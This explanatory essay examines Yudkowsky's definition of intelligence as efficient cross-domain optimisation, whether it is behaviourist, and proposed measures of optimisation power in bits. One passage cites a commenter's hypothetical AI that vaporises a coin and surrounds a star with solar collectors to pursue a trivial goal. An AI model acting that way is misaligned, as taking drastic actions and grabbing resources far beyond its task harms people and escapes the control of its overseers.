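# Intelligence as the ability to steer the future, and whether that definition is behaviourist

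## The definition and the charge of behaviourism

In a blog post on 28 October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed that intelligence is the efficient steering of the future, across many domains, into outcomes that the agent prefers, or "efficient cross-domain optimization" for short. He offered this definition (the steering definition, from here on) as what people would be wise to mean by the word once they stop using human beings as the yardstick. One reader who liked the post similarly said that the definition fitted what we should mean by "intelligence" better than what we generally do mean. The community site LessWrong later reran the post as *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, with a short summary explaining that "efficient" means intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the prior optimisation that went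 into the system.

"Steering" is a stronger word than "causing" because it implies correcting for disturbances. An asteroid can cause enormous damage without steering anything, since it does nothing to get back on course if somebody pushes it off, whereas a tiger that loses sight of its prey goes looking for it.

Another reader asked whether this definition is behaviourist. Behaviourism is a family of views that give observable behaviour priority over inner states, whether as evidence, as meaning or as explanation. The question has some force, since an observer can watch a system produce outcomes in one domain after another. But the definition also depends on preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

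### Outcomes and rankings

The outcome space is the set of ways things could turn out. In chess, it is the set of positions in which the game could end. A preference ordering ranks those outcomes, placing a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, for example, but does not specify how much better one is than another. A utility function adds this by giving each outcome a number. A player who assigns 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss values a guaranteed draw exactly as much as a coin toss between winning and losing. The ranking alone does not determine whether she would prefer the draw or the toss.

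Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation requires only the ranking. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the preceding post in his series, he measured, in bits, how small a share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. The later *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows for preferences of either kind.

He calls anything that pushes outcomes up some ranking an "optimisation process". On his account, natural selection and chess players are both examples, and intelligence is a particular kind of optimisation process.

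### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky approached the definition through a puzzle about chess. By his own account he is a very weak player who plays perhaps two games a year. If he is asked what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would play in a given position, he can only look for the best move he can find himself. He would give the same answer for an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The puzzle is what he believes, then, when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

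In *Belief in Intelligence*, he answers that the belief is a forecast about how the game ends. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. Kasparov could win in a huge number of final positions, and the forecast doesn't specify where any particular piece will stand. It is still a real prediction, because a vast number of other final positions would refute it. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he cannot guess a single turn, yet he confidently expects to arrive.

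*Expected Creative Surprises* illustrates the puzzle with a thought experiment. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down the odds he gives to each move Kasparov might make in every legal chess position. A computer then plays by picking moves at random according to those odds. For any single move, his forecast of the computer is by construction the same as his forecast of Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov, because a move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Yudkowsky has probably missed something.

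Yudkowsky explains that he can make identical forecasts for each move but opposite forecasts for the game because he is not logically omniscient. He has odds for the next move, but he does not use them to work out one consistent set of odds over whole games. He bases his belief about who will win on what he knows about Kasparov's aim and strength.

The computer in this story also illustrates a policy, which is the complete rule by which a system's inputs determine its actions (or the odds of each action, if the system acts randomly), including in situations that never arise. Most of the positions on Yudkowsky's imaginary list would never come up in any game. A spectator at a tournament sees only the moves that the policy produces in a few positions.

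Readers objected to the puzzle. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another reader answered that the two cases differ in what the observer has to know. An observer who knows the odds of left and right at each bumper can work out that the ball reaches the bottom. Yudkowsky has odds for each of Kasparov's moves, but he can't work out who wins from them without adding that Kasparov is trying to win. This seems right, but only for an observer of limited powers. Someone who knew Kasparov's policy and his opponent's exactly could calculate the ending move by move without mentioning winning.

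A third reader found none of this mysterious. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader wrote that all control systems are like this, and that you can recognise one even in a black box, where you see only the inputs and outputs. The sign is that its actions vary while the result stays steady. Calling the box a control system is a claim about what is inside it, though all the evidence comes from outside.

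The chess example seems behaviourist because anyone can check the forecast against the final position, and the forecast includes nothing about Kasparov's brain. But in the airport example, Yudkowsky says that to predict his arrival he must know that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight and can plan well enough to get him there. He describes these as properties of the friend's initial state, so they are facts about the friend, though very abstract ones. The example leaves open whether "wants" refers to anything beyond a pattern in what the friend does.

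### Two readers, two complaints

The reader who raised behaviourism began with Jeff Hawkins, whose book *On Intelligence* identifies intelligence with prediction. Yudkowsky had gone further, the reader thought, since steering is something an agent does. And if an observer cannot read an agent's source code and sees only its behaviour, then intelligence "would necessarily be a measure of steering", with the agent's "preference functions" setting the direction. Was that not behaviourism, the reader asked. (A "preference function" here could be either a ranking or a utility function.)

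The reader may not have meant this as a complaint. They go on to write that behaviourism "had been predicated as a useful field of inquiry", which may be approval or a slip for "deprecated". Hawkins also gives little support to a behavioural reading. He argues in his book that intelligence goes on in the head and is not a behaviour, and that understanding is a matter of how the brain stores memories and uses them to predict, which no external test can measure.

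Another reader commenting on the same post sided with Hawkins and objected that intelligence is "being inside the mind", with behaviour and outcomes as excellent cues to it but not part of its definition. The reader asked whether Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, would stop being intelligent at chess if no human were there to move its pieces. The same reader also doubted that an intelligent system needs preferences of its own. A machine that works out what a user wants and then explains how to get it has no target of its own to steer towards, but the reader would still call it intelligent, in the sense of being good at solving problems.

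The reply to the Deep Blue question was to ask how you would tell Deep Blue's intelligence from that of an inert metal box if Deep Blue had no means of acting at all.

These people are partly talking past one another because the dispute involves three questions: what intelligence is, what counts as evidence of it, and what explains it. A person can answer "behaviour" to any one of these without giving the same answer to the others. The second reader, for example, treats behaviour as very good evidence of intelligence but does not think intelligence is itself behaviour.

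The first reader's argument starts from evidence and ends at a definition. Its premise is that the observer cannot see inside; its conclusion is about what intelligence would then be. To get from one to the other takes a further premise, that there is nothing more to a property than what an observer can measure of it. Some behaviourists have accepted premises of that sort. Without one the inference fails, in the same way that a geologist who knows the Earth's core only through seismographs has no reason to think that the core is a set of wiggles on paper. The metal-box reply has a similar gap. It asks how one would tell, when the point at issue was what there is to be told. (And somebody with a screwdriver and enough patience could tell.)

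None of this clears the steering definition of the charge of behaviourism, since on its face it defines intelligence by what a system brings about. But Yudkowsky is not a behaviourist about explanation. He explains why a graduate student is so much faster than natural selection by appealing to how the student's mind works. It abstracts over the space of possible designs, while evolution has to run the experiments.

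### Engines, prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition in 2025 with Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but each is an engine because it turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, whether or not it has a learning module, a deliberation module or a spark of desire. They accept that other people may define the word differently for other purposes.

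The comparison helps answer the Deep Blue objection, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not spell out how. An engine is still an engine with the ignition off, so "what it does" has to mean what it would do under suitable conditions. A definition of that kind can cover a chess program with nobody to move its pieces. It also covers the program's policy, which includes what the program would do in situations nobody has observed.

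This account divides intelligence into prediction and steering. The stock market predicts in a narrow domain, since today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers the game to a win, whatever a human opponent tries.

The reason for the division is that prediction has an objective score and steering has not. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the sky is blue. If the score is simply the number she placed on the true answer, exaggeration pays. Placing 1 on blue earns 0.8 on average, while the honest 0.8 and 0.2 earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which omits the second term; the point survives.) Now let the score be the logarithm of the number placed on the truth. If she places *q* on blue, her average score is

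0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

and this is highest at *q* = 0.8, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Logarithms also add up, so the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground earn the same total whether one treats them as a single question with four answers or as two questions. Other scoring rules reward honesty, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares only the logarithm has this additional property.

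An onlooker can therefore grade a predictor by comparing its predictions with what happens, provided the predictor reveals them. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the rule to wordless anticipation, such as a person's unspoken expectation that the sky won't be black. An onlooker would have to find out what that expectation was before scoring it.

For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result in decision theory. They interpret it to mean that anything which pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. (Strictly, the theorem takes the probabilities as given and yields only the utility function. The beliefs come from related results, such as Leonard Savage's.) The phrase "well described by" is important because the theorem concerns patterns of choice, and two systems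 that work quite differently inside can satisfy it equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that real AI systems need not have separate modules for predicting and steering, and that good prediction takes some steering anyway, because it requires deciding which experiments to run.

The facts determine which beliefs are accurate, but nothing comparable determines the utility function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a completely free parameter. Two excellent predictors with the same information will converge on the same forecasts, while two excellent generals may fight for opposite sides. In their pizza example, Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the reverse tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Bob steered well if it is his, but something went wrong if it is Alice's. An observer can ask Alice what she wanted, but with a black box, the observer needs some other way to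 learn how it ranks outcomes before measuring how well it steers.

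## Measuring optimisation power in bits

An observer who is told how a black box ranks outcomes still needs a baseline measure to turn an outcome into a number using Yudkowsky's method. The baseline measure is the weight or probability that each outcome has when nothing is optimising.

### The calculation

List the outcomes from best to worst and find the one that the system achieved. Add up the baseline weight of that outcome and of all the others that rank at least as high. Divide by the total weight of all outcomes, which gives the relative size of the target that the system hit. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

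optimisation power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ weight of all outcomes)

Each halving of the target adds one bit. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky notes that 20 bits are enough to hit a target of one in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

If the system achieves the third best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, then three outcomes, including the one achieved, are at least as good as that one. The fraction is therefore 3/1,024, and the score is about 8.4 bits.

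If the ranking is reversed and nothing else changes, the same outcome is third from the bottom. Of the 1,024 outcomes, 1,022 are then at least as good, so the score is about 0.003 bits. An outcome that was fairly good for a system with the original preferences is nearly the worst possible for one with the reverse preferences.

If things were likely to turn out well anyway, with half of the baseline weight already on the top three outcomes in the original ranking, the fraction would be ½ and the score would be 1 bit.

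The outcome is the same in all three calculations, but it determines a score only when combined with a ranking and a baseline. Someone who knew only the outcome, however precisely, couldn't work out the score, because a suitable ranking and baseline can give that outcome any score from zero upwards.

Scores for unrelated aims add up. A system that hits a one-in-16 target (4 bits) and an independent one-in-64 target (6 bits) has hit a joint target of one in 1,024 (10 bits). Entropy in physics and information theory adds up in the same way, and Yudkowsky pursues the comparison in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste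 heat. Because nobody cares what happens to the photon, entropy relative to the ranking has fallen even though total physical entropy hasn't. If people cared about every stray photon as much as about the switch, Yudkowsky argues, the second law would rule out optimisation.

The baseline weight of the best outcome caps the score. One commenter on the post imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and surrounds a star with solar collectors to power its search for proof that the coin is gone.

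Another reader, Toby, compared two tasks that each require outputting ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two strings qualify (all ones and all zeros) and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although almost anybody would call the music task harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because a human sees the short program that solves it. It would be harder than the music task for somebody who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. He thinks that what impresses humans is a more complicated quantity, which one would have to build from optimisation power and many facts about humans.

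### One outcome or many

A high score can be luck. A machine that picks one of the 1,024 outcomes at random will score 8.4 bits or better, on average, three times in every 1,024 attempts.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found a related difficulty when considering machines that solve a Rubik's cube. A simplified cube might have eight states, of which one is best, one is second best and the other six are equally bad. A solver that always reaches the best state scores 3 bits. Solving the puzzle again brings its total to 6, but it would be odd to say that the solver has become stronger. A less reliable solver, which sometimes stops at the second-best state, might score 2, 2 and 3 bits in three attempts. Its average is 2⅓, but those attempts may be unrepresentative, and perhaps it reaches the best state nearly every time.

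The commenter's remedy was to distinguish the pressure a system exerts on one occasion from its power, which is the score to expect from it on average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same kind of average to score an action whose result is uncertain.

This seems to me a real improvement, but it changes what an observer can claim to have measured.

The average covers what the system would do as well as what it has done, so it depends on the policy, and the observed outcomes are only a sample. An observer who can't see inside the system can estimate the average from that sample, much as one estimates a coin's bias by tossing it.

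### Surprise and evidence

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised you would be to see an outcome this good if you were certain that no optimiser was around. He adds that this "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the rule for revising beliefs by comparing how well rival hypotheses predicted what happened. He considers highly optimised events strong evidence for optimisers.

A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if there is no real effect. Yudkowsky's fraction is also this kind of probability, called a tail area. But Bayesian updating requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this particular outcome if there is an optimiser, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits.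 Then an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome that good had only a 1-in-1,024 chance of arising without one.

The commenter accepted that the argument works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If the score is continuous and an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits, its density is 1/100 throughout that range. Without an optimiser, the density at a score of *b* bits is 2⁻ᵇ × ln 2. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2ᵇ/69. A 10-bit outcome favours an optimiser by about 15 to 1, and each further bit doubles the odds, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted.

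So the objection is correct, and the repair requires the observer to have some idea of what optimisers tend to achieve in order to treat a score as evidence. Like the ranking and the baseline, that idea has to come from something other than the outcome.

### Where the baseline comes from

Yudkowsky describes the baseline both as a random selection from the space of outcomes and as the probabilities without optimisation. These two baselines can give very different scores. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy. The room's owner thinks it would have only a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If the baseline is instead a random choice between the two states, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work.

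The absence of an optimiser is also hard to define. Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asked whether the matter that makes up the optimiser is supposed to be missing, or present but not acting, and what would count as not acting. One can imagine an answer for a program in a box. It is harder to say what the world would be like without evolution, or without a forest fire, which Altair also counts as an optimisation process because it reliably produces burnt forest.

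One reader suggested using random noise in place of the optimiser's output as the baseline. If an AI affects the world only through a network cable, the baseline is the range of futures that would follow if every signal it could send were equally likely. This usefully separates optimisation power from physical power. A paralysed person doesn't get a lower score for failing to raise an arm, because random signals can't raise it either. Altair was not convinced, since random outputs are often destructive. A car whose controls are worked at random will jerk about and hit things, whereas a car with nobody at the controls stays still. Against the random baseline, a driver would get a higher score just for leaving the car parked.

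Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic difficulty in 2012. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* cites his discussion of the measure. If outcomes are complete states of the world, each one includes whether the optimiser exists. A tidy room with a robot in it is then a different outcome from a tidy room without one, and the baseline, which describes a world without the robot, gives no weight to the outcome that the robot achieved. To get a sensible score, somebody has to decide which differences between worlds to ignore, so that both rooms count simply as "tidy".

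Armstrong also pointed out that the score depends on how many worse outcomes were possible. A machine that must print a non-negative whole number and prefers small ones will print 0. If every possible number is weighted equally, this scores about 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and about 66 with a twenty-digit printer, though the task is no harder. Similarly, an idiot king can outscore a brilliant peasant. Armstrong did not regard the king as a counterexample, because he took the measure to describe how powerful a system is in its actual position, not how good it would be in general.

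*Meaning and Agency*, which a reader quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), applies the problem to Yudkowsky's drive to the airport. In the natural baseline, his friend turns at random at every junction, but Yudkowsky expects the friend to get him there by one route or another. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping the rest of his beliefs, so he must first decide which part of the world is the agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

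Some readers were suspicious of a baseline that depends on anyone's beliefs. Garrett Baker objected that the more you know about how a system works, the less its success surprises you, so an algorithm would stop being an optimiser once you had written it yourself. This objection fails because the relevant surprise is how unexpected the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, and knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't make the room likely to tidy itself. A defender of the measure added that you can avoid imagined worlds by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in only one of them, and comparing the results.

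Another reader called the measure "behaviorist" because it depends only on which state of the world comes about and how high it ranks, not on how the agent got there. Suppose one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher. The reader also wanted the measure to reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that makes tacos rare in deserts would help, but the reader thought that constructing such a baseline was "the entire problem".

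The description fits the formula itself. Once the ranking and baseline are fixed, two systems that bring about the same outcome get the same score, however different they are inside. The experiment with the messy room also shows that a baseline can sometimes come from outward observation alone. But the experimenter has to observe the room without the robot, which no record of the robot's behaviour contains, and has to know which object to take out.

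### When a ranking is not enough

*Optimisation Measures* uses an example to show that Yudkowsky's score can go up while expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) goes down, because the score ignores how far apart the utilities are. In the example, three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the 3, and another is a coin toss between the 0 and the 4. The guaranteed 3 has the higher expected utility, at 3 against 2. But it scores only 0.58 bits, while the coin toss averages 0.79, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0.

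Yudkowsky had recognised that a ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. In *Optimization* he proposes using a utility function and asking how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. The observer must calculate these expected utilities from some set of probabilities. He warns that if the system has better information than the observer, the observer will underestimate its power. The sign of this would be that the system's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

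*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a version of the original formula that includes utilities. It multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by how far the outcome's utility exceeds that of the worst outcome, then adds up the results. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of this total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The aim was to give the second best of three outcomes more credit when it is nearly as good as the best, but the second best always scores 0. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the share from the other two is always 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

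The post identifies a different flaw, that adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility can make the score as low as you like. Such an outcome does affect the score, but under the formula printed in *Optimisation Measures* it raises the score instead of lowering it. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, achieving the 4 scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million raises the score to 1.58 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's original measure gives. An outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score in either direction.

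John Wentworth's approach, which the same post reviews, converts utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility makes an outcome twice as probable. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code based on those probabilities. But each bit is then just a unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the differences in bits, even though it changes nothing about the agent's preferences.

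*Optimisation Measures* approaches the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do. It compares the default distribution over outcomes (the baseline again) with the distribution that an action produces, and sets six formal conditions:

1. The score doesn't jump when probabilities or utilities change very slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
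3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged too.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If you choose between two actions by a random draw, your score is the average of theirs, weighted by the odds of the draw.

The second and third conditions are there because utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point represent the same preferences. The sixth makes an action's score an average of the scores for individual outcomes, as in Yudkowsky's measure.

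That measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. It fails the fourth because, with 1,024 equally likely outcomes, leaving everything to chance gives an average score of about 1.44 bits. The average is positive because every outcome except the worst has a positive score.

The post proves that any measure meeting all six conditions is expected utility with a new scale and a new zero point. It describes this as an impossibility result, though the six conditions are compatible. The sixth condition makes the score an average over outcomes, so each outcome has its own number. Under the fifth, ranking actions by the average of these numbers gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the numbers are the utilities, apart from scale and zero point, and the fourth condition sets the zero point at the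 default. One measure that meets all six conditions is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes.

The conflict is with a seventh, informal condition that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility. The post concedes that a cleverer choice of scale might still produce something interesting, but treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence against that possibility.

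Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth condition. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The optimisation in an action is the smallest disturbance that could have raised expected utility as much, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. The post measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The resulting measure of optimisation meets the first five conditions once it includes a matching term for actions that make things worse.

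The post's measure gives some odd scores. If the tidying robot succeeds half the time, it scores about 1 bit, compared with an average of 5.5 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If it succeeds every time, its score is infinite, because in the direction the post uses, the divergence is infinite whenever an action rules out something the default allowed. Reversing the divergence would give 11 bits for certain success, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

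A reader of the post doubted the fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose you could get money either by taking a menial job or by robbing somebody at gunpoint and getting away with it, and the job pays more. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimisation when it is harder to pull off. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. The exchange suggests that people want "optimisation" to cover both how difficult a result is to achieve and how desirable it is, and no single number is likely to measure both.

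People also disagree about whether utilities belong in the measure. Altair began with expected utility in 2012 but later argued for defining optimisation by a ranking alone. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls the ranking-only definition "quite limiting". The choice matters in practice for anyone judging a black box, because they need more information about the system to specify a utility function than to specify a ranking.

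### Ashby's selections

The idea of measuring intelligence by how narrowly it selects is much older than Yudkowsky's posts. W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The publisher's description of his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) calls the subject "the art of steersmanship". Ashby argues in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, a paper from the same year, that solving a problem always means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and he measures the selection in bits.

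His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Both select the same plumber, but the degree of selection differs because it depends on the set they select from.

This is very close to Yudkowsky's measure. If you rank Green's number above all the others and give every number in the directory equal probability, his formula also gives the secretary 15.6 bits. Ashby also recognised that the result alone doesn't determine the score. But his selections are either right or wrong, which amounts to a ranking with only two levels, and he counts alternatives, whereas Yudkowsky allows any baseline probabilities. Ashby also never has to discover what his machine prefers, because the designer chooses the goal, such as an economy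 with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, and builds the machine to keep searching until it finds a state that qualifies.

Ashby says he does not intend to inquire into the "real" nature of intelligence, "whatever that may mean". He notes that people have problems and want answers, but he does not think that producing a right answer is enough. A child doodling at random might write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. With 50 signs to choose from, that string of 13 symbols is one of about 2⁷³, and Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce it in code more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily have written that the sum equals 2. With some mathematical training he stops writing such things, and on Ashby's account he becomes selective by becoming less productive.

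## From optimisation power to intelligence: resources and range

Ashby's colliding molecules keep producing a true equation because they produce so much else as well. A weakness of Yudkowsky's score for optimisation power is that it ignores such failed attempts and depends on the outcome achieved. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if you ignore time, resources and the number of attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky therefore calls an optimisation process intelligent only if it is also efficient and works across many domains.

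### What the bits cost

Suppose a machine generates a million random antenna designs, tests them all and keeps the best. A design that good comes up about once in a million random tries, so *How to measure optimisation power* gives the machine a score of log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. That is about 0.00002 bits per try. If an engineer gets an equally good antenna with her fifth prototype, she also scores 19.9 bits, but her rate is about 4 bits per try.

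Natural selection is Yudkowsky's main example of a process that uses a lot of resources for each bit of optimisation. It tests a mutation by building the organism and seeing whether it leaves descendants. He cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a billion years of evolution could not achieve some of what a graduate student does in an hour. The student can rule out whole families of designs without building any of them. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky adds that human engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments as evolution would make products far superior to biology's.

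One reader thought this unfair to evolution, which has also improved its own methods of search, for example through sexual reproduction and mutation rates that respond to stress. These improvements make evolution faster than blind trial and error, though it still has to try variants out. Yudkowsky also considers the argument that evolution must be efficient because it produced efficient humans. He answers that this confuses the builder with what it built, since Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players.

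Counting resource use against a system reverses one common way of rating machines. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should count lines of code as "lines spent", not "lines produced". Yudkowsky likewise treats memory and processing power as resources used, so he considers a system less intelligent if it needs more of them to do the same job.

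Another reader replied that nobody talks this way. If a supercomputer thinks at a third-grade level and a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources, the reader argued, people will call the supercomputer more intelligent. The reader is surely right about ordinary usage, but Yudkowsky was proposing what people ought to mean by "intelligence". A natural further question is how well the phone's program would do on the supercomputer.

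An observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell how efficient the antenna machine is. The observer sees a specification go in and one antenna come out, but not the 999,999 designs the machine rejected. Measuring the machine's running time and electricity use would set an upper limit on how much computing it did, but would not show how much of that computing went into the antenna. Two machines could therefore have the same policy but differ in intelligence.

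This raises some difficulty for MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 post from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. The post favours a definition that identifies intelligence with "externally measurable performance" and leaves open how a system achieves it. A few paragraphs later, it suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. But for a system that does most of its work internally, those resources are part of how it achieves its performance.

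Yudkowsky's alternative to dividing by resources is to consider the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. The summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* treats this prior optimisation as another divisor, so a system scores higher if it took less work to build. But Yudkowsky himself proposes measuring how much prior optimisation it takes to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. On that reading, a system scores higher if systems that can do this are hard to build.

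The summary's version strangely implies that two systems identical atom for atom would differ in intelligence if one came from a billion years of selection and the other from a wildly improbable accident. Nobody could find the difference by taking them apart, because it lies entirely in their history.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He wanted a production function, a rule that gives a system's output on a task for each combination of its inputs and features. With a production function for a bakery, for example, you can work out how many more loaves a second oven would yield with the same number of bakers. Hanson thought the hard part would be grouping diverse tasks and inputs into sensible categories, and deciding which of a system's features count as its "intelligence".

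The antenna machine shows the problem with dividing bits by tries. If it makes two million tries instead of one million, it gains only one bit, so its score per try falls by almost half. Random guessing averages about 1.44 bits on a single try, so by this measure it is most intelligent when it guesses once, even though the method never changes. Another reader similarly argued that a gift of money doesn't make you less intelligent if you are already too rich to get much use from it.

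Yudkowsky conceded most of this. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he calls the division "a very naive method". He imagines a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he suspects the second mind is much better designed. He says he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

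But he did not think production functions would solve the problem. Economists compare unlike inputs and outputs by their market prices, but those prices depend on people who have already judged what things are worth. Anyone measuring how smart a whole economy is can't take that economy's own valuations for granted. The same problem arises inside a single mind. If a mind gives up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an onlooker can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using its processor.

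In the same post, Yudkowsky says he wants a definition that separates function from form and lets people recognise intelligence "by observation rather than presumption", without assuming that they already know a system's utility function. Both requirements sound behaviourist. But he also says that an operational test would be nice to have and that his definition "essentially tosses this out the window", because nobody can measure optimisation power on a real-world problem. So he can hardly think that intelligence is nothing more than the result of a measurement.

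People who test AI systems now use something close to Hanson's approach. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, plots a curve of each agent's or human's score against the money, time or tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used. The curves show the score at a fixed level of resources, the resources needed to reach a fixed score, and how quickly the score rises as resources increase.

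These measures can disagree. METR draws agents' curves flattening sooner than humans', which it thinks is accurate for most tasks today. Agents do better on small budgets and humans on large ones. When two curves cross like this, neither system is better overall, and Yudkowsky's partial ordering leaves the pair unranked.

### What counts as a resource

A later reader asked whether the definition is circular. Energy seems an objective measure of resources, but its usefulness depends on its form. A diamond is no help to somebody dying of thirst in a desert, and the energy in atomic nuclei is useless without the machinery to release it. So a resource has to be something that can be used to steer the future, and the reader could think of nothing that would use it this way except intelligent agents. If so, the definitions of intelligence and resources depend on each other. Measuring an agent's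 computing resources by the size of the box it fits in didn't help either, because the most intelligent systems might then turn out to be black holes.

A comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defines a resource by its opportunity cost. Something is a resource if it can serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. This definition refers to an agent's goals but not to its intelligence. But whether something can serve a goal still depends on what the agent can do, so uranium, for example, was not much of a resource to the Romans.

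The easiest option is to give up on a general definition of resources and compare systems that have the same budget of hours, joules or tries. IQ tests already do something like this by setting a time limit and banning calculators, although they can't equalise candidates' education. Computer Go tournaments, as one reader noted, let entrants bring their own hardware, because the point is to win. Neither practice requires a general definition of resources, but a different budget may produce a different ranking.

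Another suggestion was to drop the word "efficient", since the requirement of range could cover it. If the definition requires success at many kinds of problem, and waste counts against success in some of them, wasteful systems will do badly anyway.

### Bees, beavers and tigers

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. Yudkowsky imagines a human who watches both and then builds a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. He groups Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver because it never left the domain its makers had optimised it for. If the rules had allowed Kasparov to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. The kick takes far less optimisation than examining hundreds of millions of moves per second, but it works through a chain of causes that Deep Blue could neither model nor resist.

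A tiger will keep chasing you if you run, but it can't deal with an armoured tank or poisoned meat, because it can't learn about such things. Humans can learn about an approaching asteroid and, given enough warning, deflect it, even with black paint.

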